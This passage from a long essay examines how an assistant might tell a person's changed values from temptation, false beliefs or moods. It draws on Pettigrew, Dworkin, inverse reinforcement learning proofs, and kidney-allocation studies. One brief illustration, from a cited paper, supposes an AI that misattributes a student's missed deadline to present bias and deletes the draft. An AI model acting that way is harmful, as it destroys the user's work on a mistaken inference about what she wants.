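The obvious reply is that Blandine gave up her hope and the grandmother never did. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's earlier selves kept its values for as long as it existed. This will not convince someone who thinks of Blandine as a single person who changed her mind. Pettigrew claims only that she *may* give her past values some weight and, in some cases, perhaps should. A much stronger requirement would keep people carrying out the first plan they made, so they could never act on new values.

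How the change came about also affects which values are the person's own. Bill, a lifelong atheist who was proud of facing death without religion, is dying and terrified, and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, is overwhelmed by Michelangelo's *Pietà* in Rome and converts. On the way home she is fatally injured, and she asks for a priest too. Pettigrew thinks Brenda's values have changed and that she may act on them. He suspects that Bill's have not, and that fear is pushing Bill to act against them. If so, Bill's case belongs with those of passing emotional states, though a priest might still comfort him.

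### Combining the selves

Pettigrew's own answer is to combine all of a person's selves, much as a committee combines the views of its members. For each possible outcome o, the value to use in deciding is

U(o) = w₁U_past(o) + w₂U_present(o) + w₃U_future(o),

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, and U_future is how the person would value the outcome if it came about. If the person is unsure what will happen or how their values will change, they weight the possibilities by how likely they now think each one is.

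Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has job offers as a police officer and as a conservation officer. She values independence fairly highly, and police work leaves little room for it. But she has read studies suggesting that police training makes people value conformity more. Pettigrew supposes that she rated life as a police officer at 2 in the past and still does, but would rate it at 18 after joining. Working as a conservation officer would not change her values, and she would rate that life at 6 throughout.

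| Weights on past, present and future | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 7.3 | 6 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 3.6 | 6 |

Aneri should join the police if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight, and turn them down if it gets less. Only the weights differ between the rows. How she divides the remaining weight between her past and present selves doesn't matter, because they agree.

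So the answer depends on what determines the weights. Pettigrew thinks that every self should get some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent, and that a past self who made sacrifices may have earned more. Beyond that, people may give more weight to selves they feel closely connected to through shared memories or values.

He includes shared values because of cases like Fernando's. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity when he retires, although he expects that by then he will want to leave the money to his children. Suppose his past and present selves prefer giving by 4 points and his retired self prefers keeping the money by 10. If the retired self has a weight of 0.2, the weighted total favors giving by 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. If the retired self instead prefers keeping the money by 20 points, the total favors keeping it by 0.8. It seems wrong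 that Fernando should defer to his later self merely because that self will be more extreme. If the later self's weight falls to 0.1 as its values move further from his present ones, the total favors giving again, by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6.

This fix has a drawback, because the more a choice would transform someone, the less weight the fix gives to the person they would become. It works well for Fernando, who dislikes what he expects to become, but less well for someone raised in a narrow community who might flourish outside it even though they now find the outside world alien.

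The numbers also have to be on the same scale, as they did when averaging Alice's calm and upset evaluations. A person's choices at one time show how large one difference in value is compared with another, but not how large either is compared with a difference felt by a later self. If Aneri's future 18 were equal to a 9 on her present scale, her future self would need a weight of more than 4/7, instead of 1/4, for the police to score higher. Her choices before and after joining would be the same in both cases. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem, and his method depends on how well it can be solved.

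Even so, the method is better than a rule that always favours one self, because it helps identify what people disagree about. Two friends who advise Aneri differently may agree on every fact and differ only over how much her future self should count. The method also lets Aneri choose the weights, since an adviser who chose them would be making the decision for her. Pettigrew compares the present self to the chief executive of a company, because it decides on behalf of all the selves, within limits, and then hands the job to the next one.

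### Which changes are legitimate?

Deciding how much a future self should count doesn't settle whether anyone had the right to bring that self about. Governments sometimes "nudge" people by changing how they present a choice, such as by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it affects would, on reflection, judge themselves better off. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein later noticed a problem with this test. If a government nudged someone who did not want children into adopting, they might come to love the child so much that they approved of the nudge.

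Pettigrew replaces this test with one that requires the combined values to favour the nudge both before and after it. In his example, a person at first rates life without a child at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 after becoming a parent. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, well above 12, so he concludes the nudge would be legitimate.

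That is hard to accept. With these numbers, parenthood comes out ahead beforehand as long as the future self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight. On this view, anyone who could predict that a person would come to adore something would be allowed to steer them into it. In an earlier survey, *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) himself imagined a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child. He wrote that this seems incompatible with the person's autonomy even if they are grateful afterwards. The combined values leave out how the change came about, which matters whether a government, a spouse or an AI causes it.

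People also choose to do things that change them, such as becoming a parent. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices like this, which change a person's core values and teach them something they could not have learned any other way. She argues that people cannot know what having a child will be like for them until they have one, so they cannot put a value on it in the usual way. She suggests that they ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Pettigrew replies that people can still estimate their future values, partly from what others report. Paul worries that someone who relies on such reports would be basing one of the most personal decisions of their life on statistics about other people.

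Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects to treating such changes as a leap from one set of values to another, because many people work gradually toward a new value. A student might take a music class because she suspects there is something in classical music that she cannot yet hear. She doesn't love the music yet, but she isn't taking the class only for the credits. She acts on a reason she only partly grasps and expects to understand better later. Her later self has a special claim because her earlier self was trying to become it. If she asks an assistant to stop her from dropping the class, then finds it dull in the third week, the assistant has good reason to encourage her to continue. However, a recruit to a cult could describe their progress in much the same way.

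At the other extreme, some people come to value different things because they have no choice. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls such preferences adaptive and argues that satisfying them does not show that a person is well off. Elster distinguishes the fox, whose preference changes without his noticing, from someone who deliberately learns to want what they can have.

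Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009. A student who is not good enough to play professional sport, and comes to prefer teaching, has adapted to what is available, but it would be absurd to tell her that her love of teaching doesn't count. Bruckner proposes that an adaptive preference is worth pursuing if the person endorses it on reflection. This test works for the teacher, but it is less reliable for someone whose upbringing has also taught them to approve of having little, because the standards they reflect with may have adapted too.

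The researcher Nora Ammann, who addresses the question for AI, judges a change of values by how it happens. She considers it legitimate to the extent that the person keeps the ability to steer their own development. Callard's student meets this standard, since she chose the class, can question the teacher and can leave, but the person whom the government blackmailed does not, however happy they are now. Ammann's standard fits most people's reactions to these cases better than a test of later approval does. But the ability to steer is a matter of degree, and nobody has it fully. Parents, friends and accidents shape everyone's values, and we don't usually think this makes the values less our own.

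### Patients who rate their lives highly

People with serious chronic illnesses tend to rate their lives higher than healthy people expect they would rate their own if they had the same illness, as the dialysis ratings showed. Illness may have changed their values, or they may be claiming to be happier than they are or using the rating scale differently from healthy people.

*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes several tests of these explanations. The results suggest that the patients' contentment is real. In one study, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half that the call came from their clinic and the other half only that it came from a university. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with life, so the patients did not seem to be exaggerating for their doctors. In another study, dialysis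 patients and healthy people carried devices that beeped at random times for a week and asked about their mood. The two groups' moods differed only slightly. People with diabetes or emphysema also rated 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia, and used the scale the same way as people without those conditions.

People with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that empties the bowel into a bag, had moods close to those of people without one, but their values had changed less than this suggests. When Loewenstein and Ubel asked them to imagine they had ten years left to live, the median patient would have given up 18 of those 120 months to have normal bowel function again, which suggests that patients, unlike Elster's fox, still wanted what they had lost.

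So the same patient can give two conflicting evaluations on the same day. An AI that learned from mood reports would conclude that the illness hardly matters, while one that learned from the trade-offs would conclude that it matters a great deal. Loewenstein and Ubel think neither measure is enough, because choices can rest on poor predictions and mood leaves out things people care about for good reason, such as meaning and the range of things they can do. For example, Sigmund Freud refused anything stronger than aspirin for severe pain because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly.

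Their trade-off question is also a useful check on adaptive preferences in general. Asking what someone would give up to have something back can show whether they have really stopped wanting it. If Alice had stopped hoping for a long life only because she could not afford treatment, she would probably eagerly accept free treatment. She would also accept it in the fourth version of her story, since she still counts the harm at −20, but accepting it would not make her care any less about her friends.

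### Margo and her directive

The hardest cases arise when the later self can no longer understand the earlier one. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed one in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, seemed remarkably happy. She painted the same picture over and over, enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and turned the pages of mystery novels without following the plot. Dworkin asked readers to suppose that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

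Dworkin thought that Margo's doctors should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a good one. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the view she formed earlier is still the one that counts.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this would mean letting a contented woman die for the sake of concerns she no longer has. She argued that many people care less than Dworkin supposed about making their lives coherent. Those who sign such documents may also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and they lose the chance to change their minds. Margo will never be able to revise her directive, unlike someone with bipolar disorder, who can revise a self-binding directive once an episode ends.

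The research on adaptation partly supports Dresser, since healthy people underestimate how content patients are. But it also supports Dworkin on one point, that someone could know she would be happy with dementia and still not want to live that way. Loewenstein and Ubel found that an exercise reminding people how well they had adapted to past events raised their estimates of the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. In a further experiment, which also covered colostomy and chronic pain, the exercise did not significantly change how much of their life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid the condition. None of these studies concerned dementia, which may take away a person's ability to care about what they have lost.

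Weighing the two selves against each other does not settle the dispute either. When Margo signed the document, she might have given a future self with dementia very little weight, since it would share few of her memories or values. The Margo who now has pneumonia cannot set any weights, so someone else must choose them for her, and they cannot do that without siding with either Dworkin or Dresser.

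### Alice and her friends

Unlike Margo, March Alice understands why January Alice gave the instruction, and she has decided that other things matter more. Dworkin's argument favours March Alice because he would defer to an earlier self only when the later one can no longer make that kind of judgment. Dresser's argument also favours her, because Dresser would defer to the person as she is now.

Combining the ratings of her different selves probably gives the same result. If January Alice rates the dinner at −10, and March Alice and her later selves rate it at +5, then ordering it is better as long as January Alice's rating gets less than a third of the weight. March Alice might give that rating more weight than this, perhaps because she kept to a strict diet for months, but that is for her to consider and doesn't give the assistant a reason to overrule her.

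The assistant should therefore remind Alice of the instruction once, ask whether she wants to cancel it, and order the food if she does. It doesn't need to make her wait until tomorrow, as it might if she were asking because the food was close or she'd had a bad day. She gave the instruction in January to protect something she cared about from moments of weakness. Enforcing it after she has thought it over and changed her mind would let her January priorities permanently override her current ones.

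Suppose Alice had earlier written, like the nobleman, "refuse me even if I come to care about other things". The assistant should read this back to March Alice and ask whether her values have changed in that way. If she says they have and still wants to cancel the instruction, the assistant should cancel it, because she will bear nearly all the consequences herself, whereas the nobleman's decision also affects the peasants waiting for his land.

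The assistant also shouldn't infer too much from her decision. She has come to care more about evenings with her friends, but that isn't evidence that she wants fast food when she eats alone or has stopped caring about her health. The assistant should ask whether she wants to keep the instruction for other nights and continue reminding her to refill her prescription.

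## Can an AI tell which source is at work?

Each version of Alice's story included the cause. A real assistant would have to infer it from only what she does and says. A program can do this to some extent, provided it starts with the right assumptions about how people's desires lead to their actions.

### One route, several explanations

In 2015, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* described a program that infers a person's beliefs, biases and preferences together from the routes they take to places to eat. It considers many possible cognitive states θ. Each combines beliefs about which places are open, a value for each meal, a discount rate, a rationality parameter β, and whether the person foresees their own reversals. For each state, the program calculates how likely the observed route would be, then applies Bayes' rule:

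P(θ | route) ∝ P(route | θ) × P(θ).

P(θ) is how probable the state was before anyone saw the route, and P(θ | route) is how probable it is afterwards.

On one route, a walker heads for a vegetarian café, turns off just before reaching it and eats at a doughnut shop, although another doughnut shop was closer to the starting point. The walker may have meant to eat at the café and given in to temptation. They may not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or they may like the farther one better. Or they may have chosen badly at random, which the program represents with a low β.

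Invented numbers can illustrate what temptation would imply about the walker's preferences. Suppose a doughnut is worth 12 and the café meal 20, and the walker discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per minute. The nearer doughnut shop is five minutes away, the farther one six and the café eight. At the start, the nearer doughnut has a present value of 12/6 = 2 and the café meal 20/9, or about 2.2, so the walker sets off for the café. Five minutes later, the farther doughnut shop is one minute away and the café three. The doughnut is now worth 12/2 = 6 and the meal 20/4 = 5, so the walker stops there for a doughnut. If the meal had been worth less than 18, the walker would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it had been worth more than 24, they would have continued to the café. So if temptation is the right explanation, someone who ends up at the farther doughnut shop prefers the café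 meal, though not by too much.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. They showed one group two earlier trips on which the walker had chosen the café, followed by this route, and told them that the walker knew which places were open. These judges found temptation the most plausible explanation. Another 31 people saw the route without this background and wrote their own explanations. They suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer shop or preferred the farther one more often than they suggested temptation. The program also ranked these two explanations above temptation when given the same information.

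In a last test, the walker ate doughnuts on two trips and on a third took a long detour to the café that avoided the doughnut shop. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent thought so too, but with a margin of error of seven percentage points, they were about evenly split. A program that did not account for present bias would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the detour as noise. The agreement between the program and the judges shows only that its inferences somewhat resemble people's, since the walker was imaginary and nobody could check the answer.

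### A slip or a hidden reason

Even the standard choice model can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose Alice picks the fish on 73 evenings out of 100 and a burger on the other 27. Reward-learning researchers usually treat the burgers as noise. Economists often use the same formula but assume that she picks the best option every time, and that the value of each option includes something she knows and the observer doesn't, such as an invitation from a friend. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that the two approaches lead to the same choice probabilities. Fitting the formula to more of Alice's dinners therefore can't show how many of the 27 burgers were mistakes.

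Owain Evans gave a similar example in an interview with Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*. Someone promises to clean the house, then gets a last-minute invitation to a party and can't resist. They may be biased towards the present, or they may value living for the moment. Evans said that telling biases from values is difficult or even impossible in general.

### Why behaviour fits every set of values

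There is a proof behind the word "impossible". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's reasoning and biases. Their behaviour, π, is a complete list of what they would do in every situation. An explanation of the person is a pair for which

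p(R) = π.

They then suppose that an AI already knows π perfectly, so it could learn nothing more by watching Alice. Even so, at least three very different pairs fit everything she does.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
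| Indifferent | Follows a fixed list and ignores rewards | 0 for everything |

All three explanations predict that she will forbid fast food in January and ask for it in March. The rational explanation implies that she has never made a mistake, while the anti-rational one implies that she has never done anything she wanted to do. *Any* reward function fits her behavior, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces her policy π anyway.

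Opposite explanations of the same choice can also both be quite natural. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a very strong hand, but whose opponent bets as though his is even stronger. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and infers from his confidence that he will. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. Seeing the procedure she used to decide could show which explanation is right, but for a human player, someone would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

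The practical consequences could be serious, because any reward function fits the behaviour, so the AI can't exclude one under which its own plan is terrible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best one available. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any plan could have.

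When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Applying the planner in a pair to its reward function yields Alice's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each pair in the table needs only a program for her behaviour plus a few extra lines, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

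A sensible explanation also has to specify which of Alice's choices are errors and how large the errors are. For instance, it has to explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this added detail probably makes the sensible explanation longer than the absurd ones. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function in any sensible explanation also gives another explanation of about the same length, in which Alice wants the opposite.

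The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture that one can reasonably doubt. If Alice's brain contains something like goals and an imperfect method for pursuing them, describing these might be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. Physicists likewise expect that a few laws and a starting state describe the universe more briefly than a list of everything that happens in it. Simplicity might then favour the sensible explanation, though perhaps only slightly over its reversed version. But the brain may not divide neatly into goals and a method, and then someone would still have to decide which parts count as what Alice wants.

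People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and an AI would also need some to judge people's mistakes.

In many settings, it works well to assume that people are trying to achieve their goals and mostly know how. Rawat and Rust describe how engineers used data from 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumption is fairly safe for travellers, but much less safe for someone who gives her assistant two contradictory instructions about dinner.

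### Learning the bias from data

An AI might avoid some assumptions by learning how people plan instead of being told. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a neural network that learned to imitate how a person plans. The paper illustrates the danger of assuming the wrong bias with a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An AI that attributed the missed deadline to present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

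Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This still leaves the anti-rational explanation open, so they added one of two assumptions. Either the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or it starts by assuming that the person is close to rational.

They tested the idea on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids, where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, with or without random noise. The table shows the reward an AI would earn by acting on what it inferred, as a share of the maximum possible.

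| What the learner did | Average share of the best reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed rationality with random noise | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility proof. But the neural network was also an imperfect planner. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, a learner with an exact planner earned 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network that had learned from known rewards. When the person's choices were noisy, that learner earned only 8.7 per cent, because it still assumed perfect rationality. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for now, an AI would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists already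 know about biases.

Later work has largely removed the technical weakness. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The network comes close to the highest possible score on the grid tasks and can infer the goals of robot movements from very poor demonstrations. They prove that, with enough data, the method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows, as long as the new behaviour is of the same kind as the training examples.

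However, the training examples must include the correct rewards. An experimenter can supply these by giving people a goal and watching how they pursue it, which could reveal a lot about how they plan. But for Alice's dinner, the correct label would be what the burger is actually worth to her, and her two evaluations disagree about that. A network trained on labels that matched her January evaluation would learn to reproduce that evaluation.

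### When the AI already knows the bias

Even an AI that knew exactly how a person discounts the future couldn't identify their reward function from their behaviour alone. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this is so even for someone who discounts exponentially and chooses well apart from random noise. For example, ignoring discounting, one could add 5 points whenever the person enters a park and subtract 5 whenever they leave. The two changes would cancel out for someone who walks through the park, so their choice of route would stay the same. This kind of ambiguity is harmless as long as the AI discounts in the same way as the person, in the same environment.

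It can harm people who discount hyperbolically. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, gives the example of someone who can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. The first column of the table shows the rewards in that example. The second column shows an invented alternative, for someone who likes being a member but gets nothing out of exercise.

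| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits afterwards | 30 | 0 |

Let k be 1 per step, so that a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a third. For the person who wants to be fit, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy the membership. At the gym door, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. For the person who likes being a member, buying is worth 1 and exercising is worth −1. If β is 1 and neither person foresees a reversal, each buys the membership 73 per cent of the time and, once they have it, exercises 27 per cent of the time.

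The person who wants to be fit would gain 13 points from buying the membership and exercising, so an AI that gave every step equal weight should encourage them to go. It should leave the other person alone, because they would lose a point by exercising. But the AI could not tell which person it was serving from any record of these two choices, however long.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In almost any environment where a person's actions affect what happens next, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in the person but a different optimal plan for an AI that discounts the future differently from the person. The result is about behaviour in one environment, though, and a new situation can distinguish the two reward functions. For example, the AI could ask whether the person would buy a membership at a gym that is about to close. Someone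 who wants to be fit would usually say no, while someone who likes being a member would usually say yes.

### Unstable judgments about kidneys

Data from real people raise the same difficulty. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues is the most detailed test so far of whether repeated choices can reveal why someone's judgments change. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. An earlier study of unstable judgments about kidney allocation, by Boerstler and colleagues in 2024, had fewer than 50 participants.

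The six repeated pairs ranged from the easiest two, in which seven of the eight features favoured one patient, to the hardest two, in which four features favoured each. Apart from difficulty, people's answers also varied more when they used more features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide. Between 6 and 20 per cent of answers changed. Some of these changes may have been random, but not all of them were.

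The researchers then split the participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and once by how well the models fitted to their separate sessions agreed with each other.

| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then relied on fewer |
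| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, and kept changing their importance |

Instability made people harder to predict. A small neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. The gap was 5 points for one language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's choices together, but it predicted every group less accurately. Predictions for people who were unstable in both ways also tended to get worse as time passed after the session used for training.

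The people who came to rely on fewer features are the hardest to interpret, because they could make the same sequence of choices whether they had worked out what mattered to them or grown tired of the task. An AI should follow a participant's later choices if she has decided that the years of life a transplant would add matter more than anything else, but her earlier, more careful choices are the better guide if she has only found a quick way to finish.

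If she were only tired, her choices should become simpler during each session and more complex again at the start of the next, after two days' rest. But boredom could last from one session to the next, as a settled judgment would. To tell these two apart, a researcher could offer her a single pair on another day, with plenty of time and a reason to care about the answer, and see whether the other features affected her choice again.

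The people with unstable answers are similarly hard to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case an AI should wait for one, or they may think such serious decisions deserve a fresh look each time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices don't contain enough information about *why* people change their minds, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. Their participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients over two weeks at most, so the study can't show how doctors' judgments change over a career.

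### Asking again

An assistant that can talk to Alice, not just watch her, can give her the facts, reword the question, wait, or ask for her reasons. Her replies are still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers them too, and an indifferent planner could produce any answer she gives. These tests are informative only if we assume that people usually mean what they say and respond sensibly to evidence. That assumption is modest, but even if it holds, the tests can still go wrong in more ordinary ways.

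Correcting the article tests for a false belief only if Alice accepts the correction. The assistant can check by asking what she now thinks the chance of harm is. If her estimate hasn't changed, she is still judging the meal by the wrong figure. If she changes her answer about the meal, the false belief still may not have been the reason for her first answer. She might give up the burger because the conversation frightened her, or because she wanted the assistant to stop talking about her health.

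Rewording a question can reveal a framing effect, such as the one with survival and death rates. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. Rewording also won't reveal a bias that affects the answer to every version. A person who neglects distant harms may do so whether the assistant talks about years lost or years kept. And rewording can change the question by accident. If Alice declines the same meal when it's offered for next Thursday, she may be less tempted because it's further off, or she may have other plans.

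A person whose answer changes with the wording of a question may not have a settled view. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. Someone like this may be making up her mind as she answers, in which case no version of the question would reveal an existing opinion.

The natural way to test for a passing mood is to wait and ask again, but a single repeat is weak evidence because people sometimes answer the same question differently anyway. Suppose the assistant considers a passing mood and a change of values equally likely. If the cause was a mood, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice will answer differently tomorrow, since the mood may not have lifted. If her values have changed, there is still a 15 per cent chance that she will answer differently, which is within the range that Keswani and colleagues found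 for repeated questions. If she does answer differently, the probability that the cause was a mood rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.15), or 80 per cent. If she gives the same answer, it falls only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.85), or 32 per cent.

The assistant should also ask at different times of day, as the researchers did in the snack experiment. If it always asks at six in the evening, when Alice is hungry, a passing appetite will look like a lasting preference. But if it waits a long time between questions, she may learn something new, and the assistant could then mistake the effect of better information for the end of a mood.

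Asking for reasons can separate explanations that predict the same choices. "The article says it's safe" and "I'd rather spend the evening with my friends" point to different causes, even if Alice orders the same burger either way. But people do not always know why they choose as they do. In the kidney study, the participants whose answers were most stable also showed the largest gap between how important they said each feature was and how much it seemed to affect their choices. They apparently relied on a few features but reported that many mattered. People also tend to overlook their own biases, so an impatient person may sincerely give a different explanation.

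Discussing a person's evaluation with her can also change it. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice in a puzzle about risk was rational, then gave them arguments for one side. Some participants changed their minds. They may have seen a mistake or given way to a persuasive expert. If an assistant argued with Alice about her reasons and she came to agree with it, it would have the same trouble telling which had happened.

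Using several tests together helps because each has different weaknesses. If Alice knows the real risk, gives the same answer however and whenever the assistant asks, and has reasons that fit her other choices, a change of values is the most likely explanation. But the assistant would reach that conclusion mainly by ruling out the alternatives. If she had been depressed for months and had stopped caring what happened to her, she might still pass every test.

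## Is there a true preference underneath the errors?

An assistant may be unable to find out why Alice changed her mind, but there could still be a fact about what she would want without any errors. The economist John Harsanyi thought there was such a fact. In 1977 he distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in what they do, from their true preferences. True preferences, also called idealised preferences, are what the person would prefer if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing.

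Harsanyi believed that only a person's own wants can determine what is good for them, but he also saw that people want things that are bad for them. He reconciled these views by arguing that such wants conflict with what the person prefers at a deeper level.

In the first three versions of Alice's story, meeting these conditions would undo the effects of the false article, the nearby food and the bad day. In the fourth version, January Alice and March Alice both already meet all three conditions, so each has a true preference, and the two preferences conflict.

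In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi later renamed true preferences "informed preferences" and counted only a person's present ones. That rule favours March Alice, but it does not follow from the three conditions, which she meets no better than January Alice does. Harsanyi adopted it to avoid the problems that changing desires cause for theories like his.

The same paper points out that nobody has direct access to the correct facts. We have to work out another person's informed preferences from our own best information, so two observers who disagree about the facts will reach different answers about the same person. Alice, using her own information, will find that her informed preferences match her actual ones. An assistant that aims to serve her true preference can therefore only serve its own estimate of it. Harsanyi thought such an estimate usually didn't justify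 force. For example, he thought we have no duty to buy an alcoholic another drink, but also no right to stop him from drinking.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers had already used imaginary perfect judges to explain morality. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent. But an impartial observer gives Alice's interests no special weight, so the theory suits questions about right and wrong better than questions about what is good for her.

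Under Richard Brandt's test, published in 1979, a person's desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures what would happen if they satisfied the desire and if they did not. Harsanyi objected that a drug addict's craving might survive this treatment and so count as rational, even if the addict had concluded that he would be much better off without it. Harsanyi thought the addict's own considered judgment should determine whether the craving was rational, and that the addict could try medication or hypnosis if picturing the consequences did not remove it.

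A perfectly informed person may also have different tastes from the actual person. Someone who dislikes caviar might love it after training their palate, but that is no reason to serve it to them tonight. Peter Railton's 1986 version of the theory avoids this mistake by treating the informed self as an adviser, whose role is to judge what the actual person should want, given the actual person's situation. A version of Alice who knew all of medicine might enjoy planning every meal, but advise the real Alice to follow two simple rules.

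### Extrapolating one person's wishes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to AI. He proposed a goal for a superhuman AI that would serve all of humanity, starting with an example about one person. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B.

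Yudkowsky works out a person's volition by asking what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished they were. The last condition goes beyond Harsanyi's. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, ostensibly because Steve hurts people but really because Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because Fred himself would disown the motive.

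Yudkowsky describes three ways the result may still be unclear. *Spread* means that the person could plausibly end up wanting several different things. *Muddle* means that their wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. In the case of Alice's false article, the distance is short, since she would probably agree once she saw the evidence. Yudkowsky thinks people should not act on a friend's supposed volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree.

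He would also trust the warnings of a distant version of a person more than its recommendations. For example, if our far wiser selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that may be a good reason not to destroy cheesecake, but it is a poor reason to fill our lives with it.

### Can one mind compare every life?

An adviser who compares lives seems to need to know what each would be like from the inside. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the approach unworkable. A person can learn some things only by living through them, as with the transformative experiences described earlier, and some lives depend on not having lived any other. Someone who has never left a small religious village may be content partly because she can't imagine anything else. An adviser who remembers ten other lives will not experience the village as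 she does.

The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next. But then it would need some way to compare the lives afterwards, and the judgments it made while living them might conflict. For example, it might prefer the village while living in the village and the city while living in the city.

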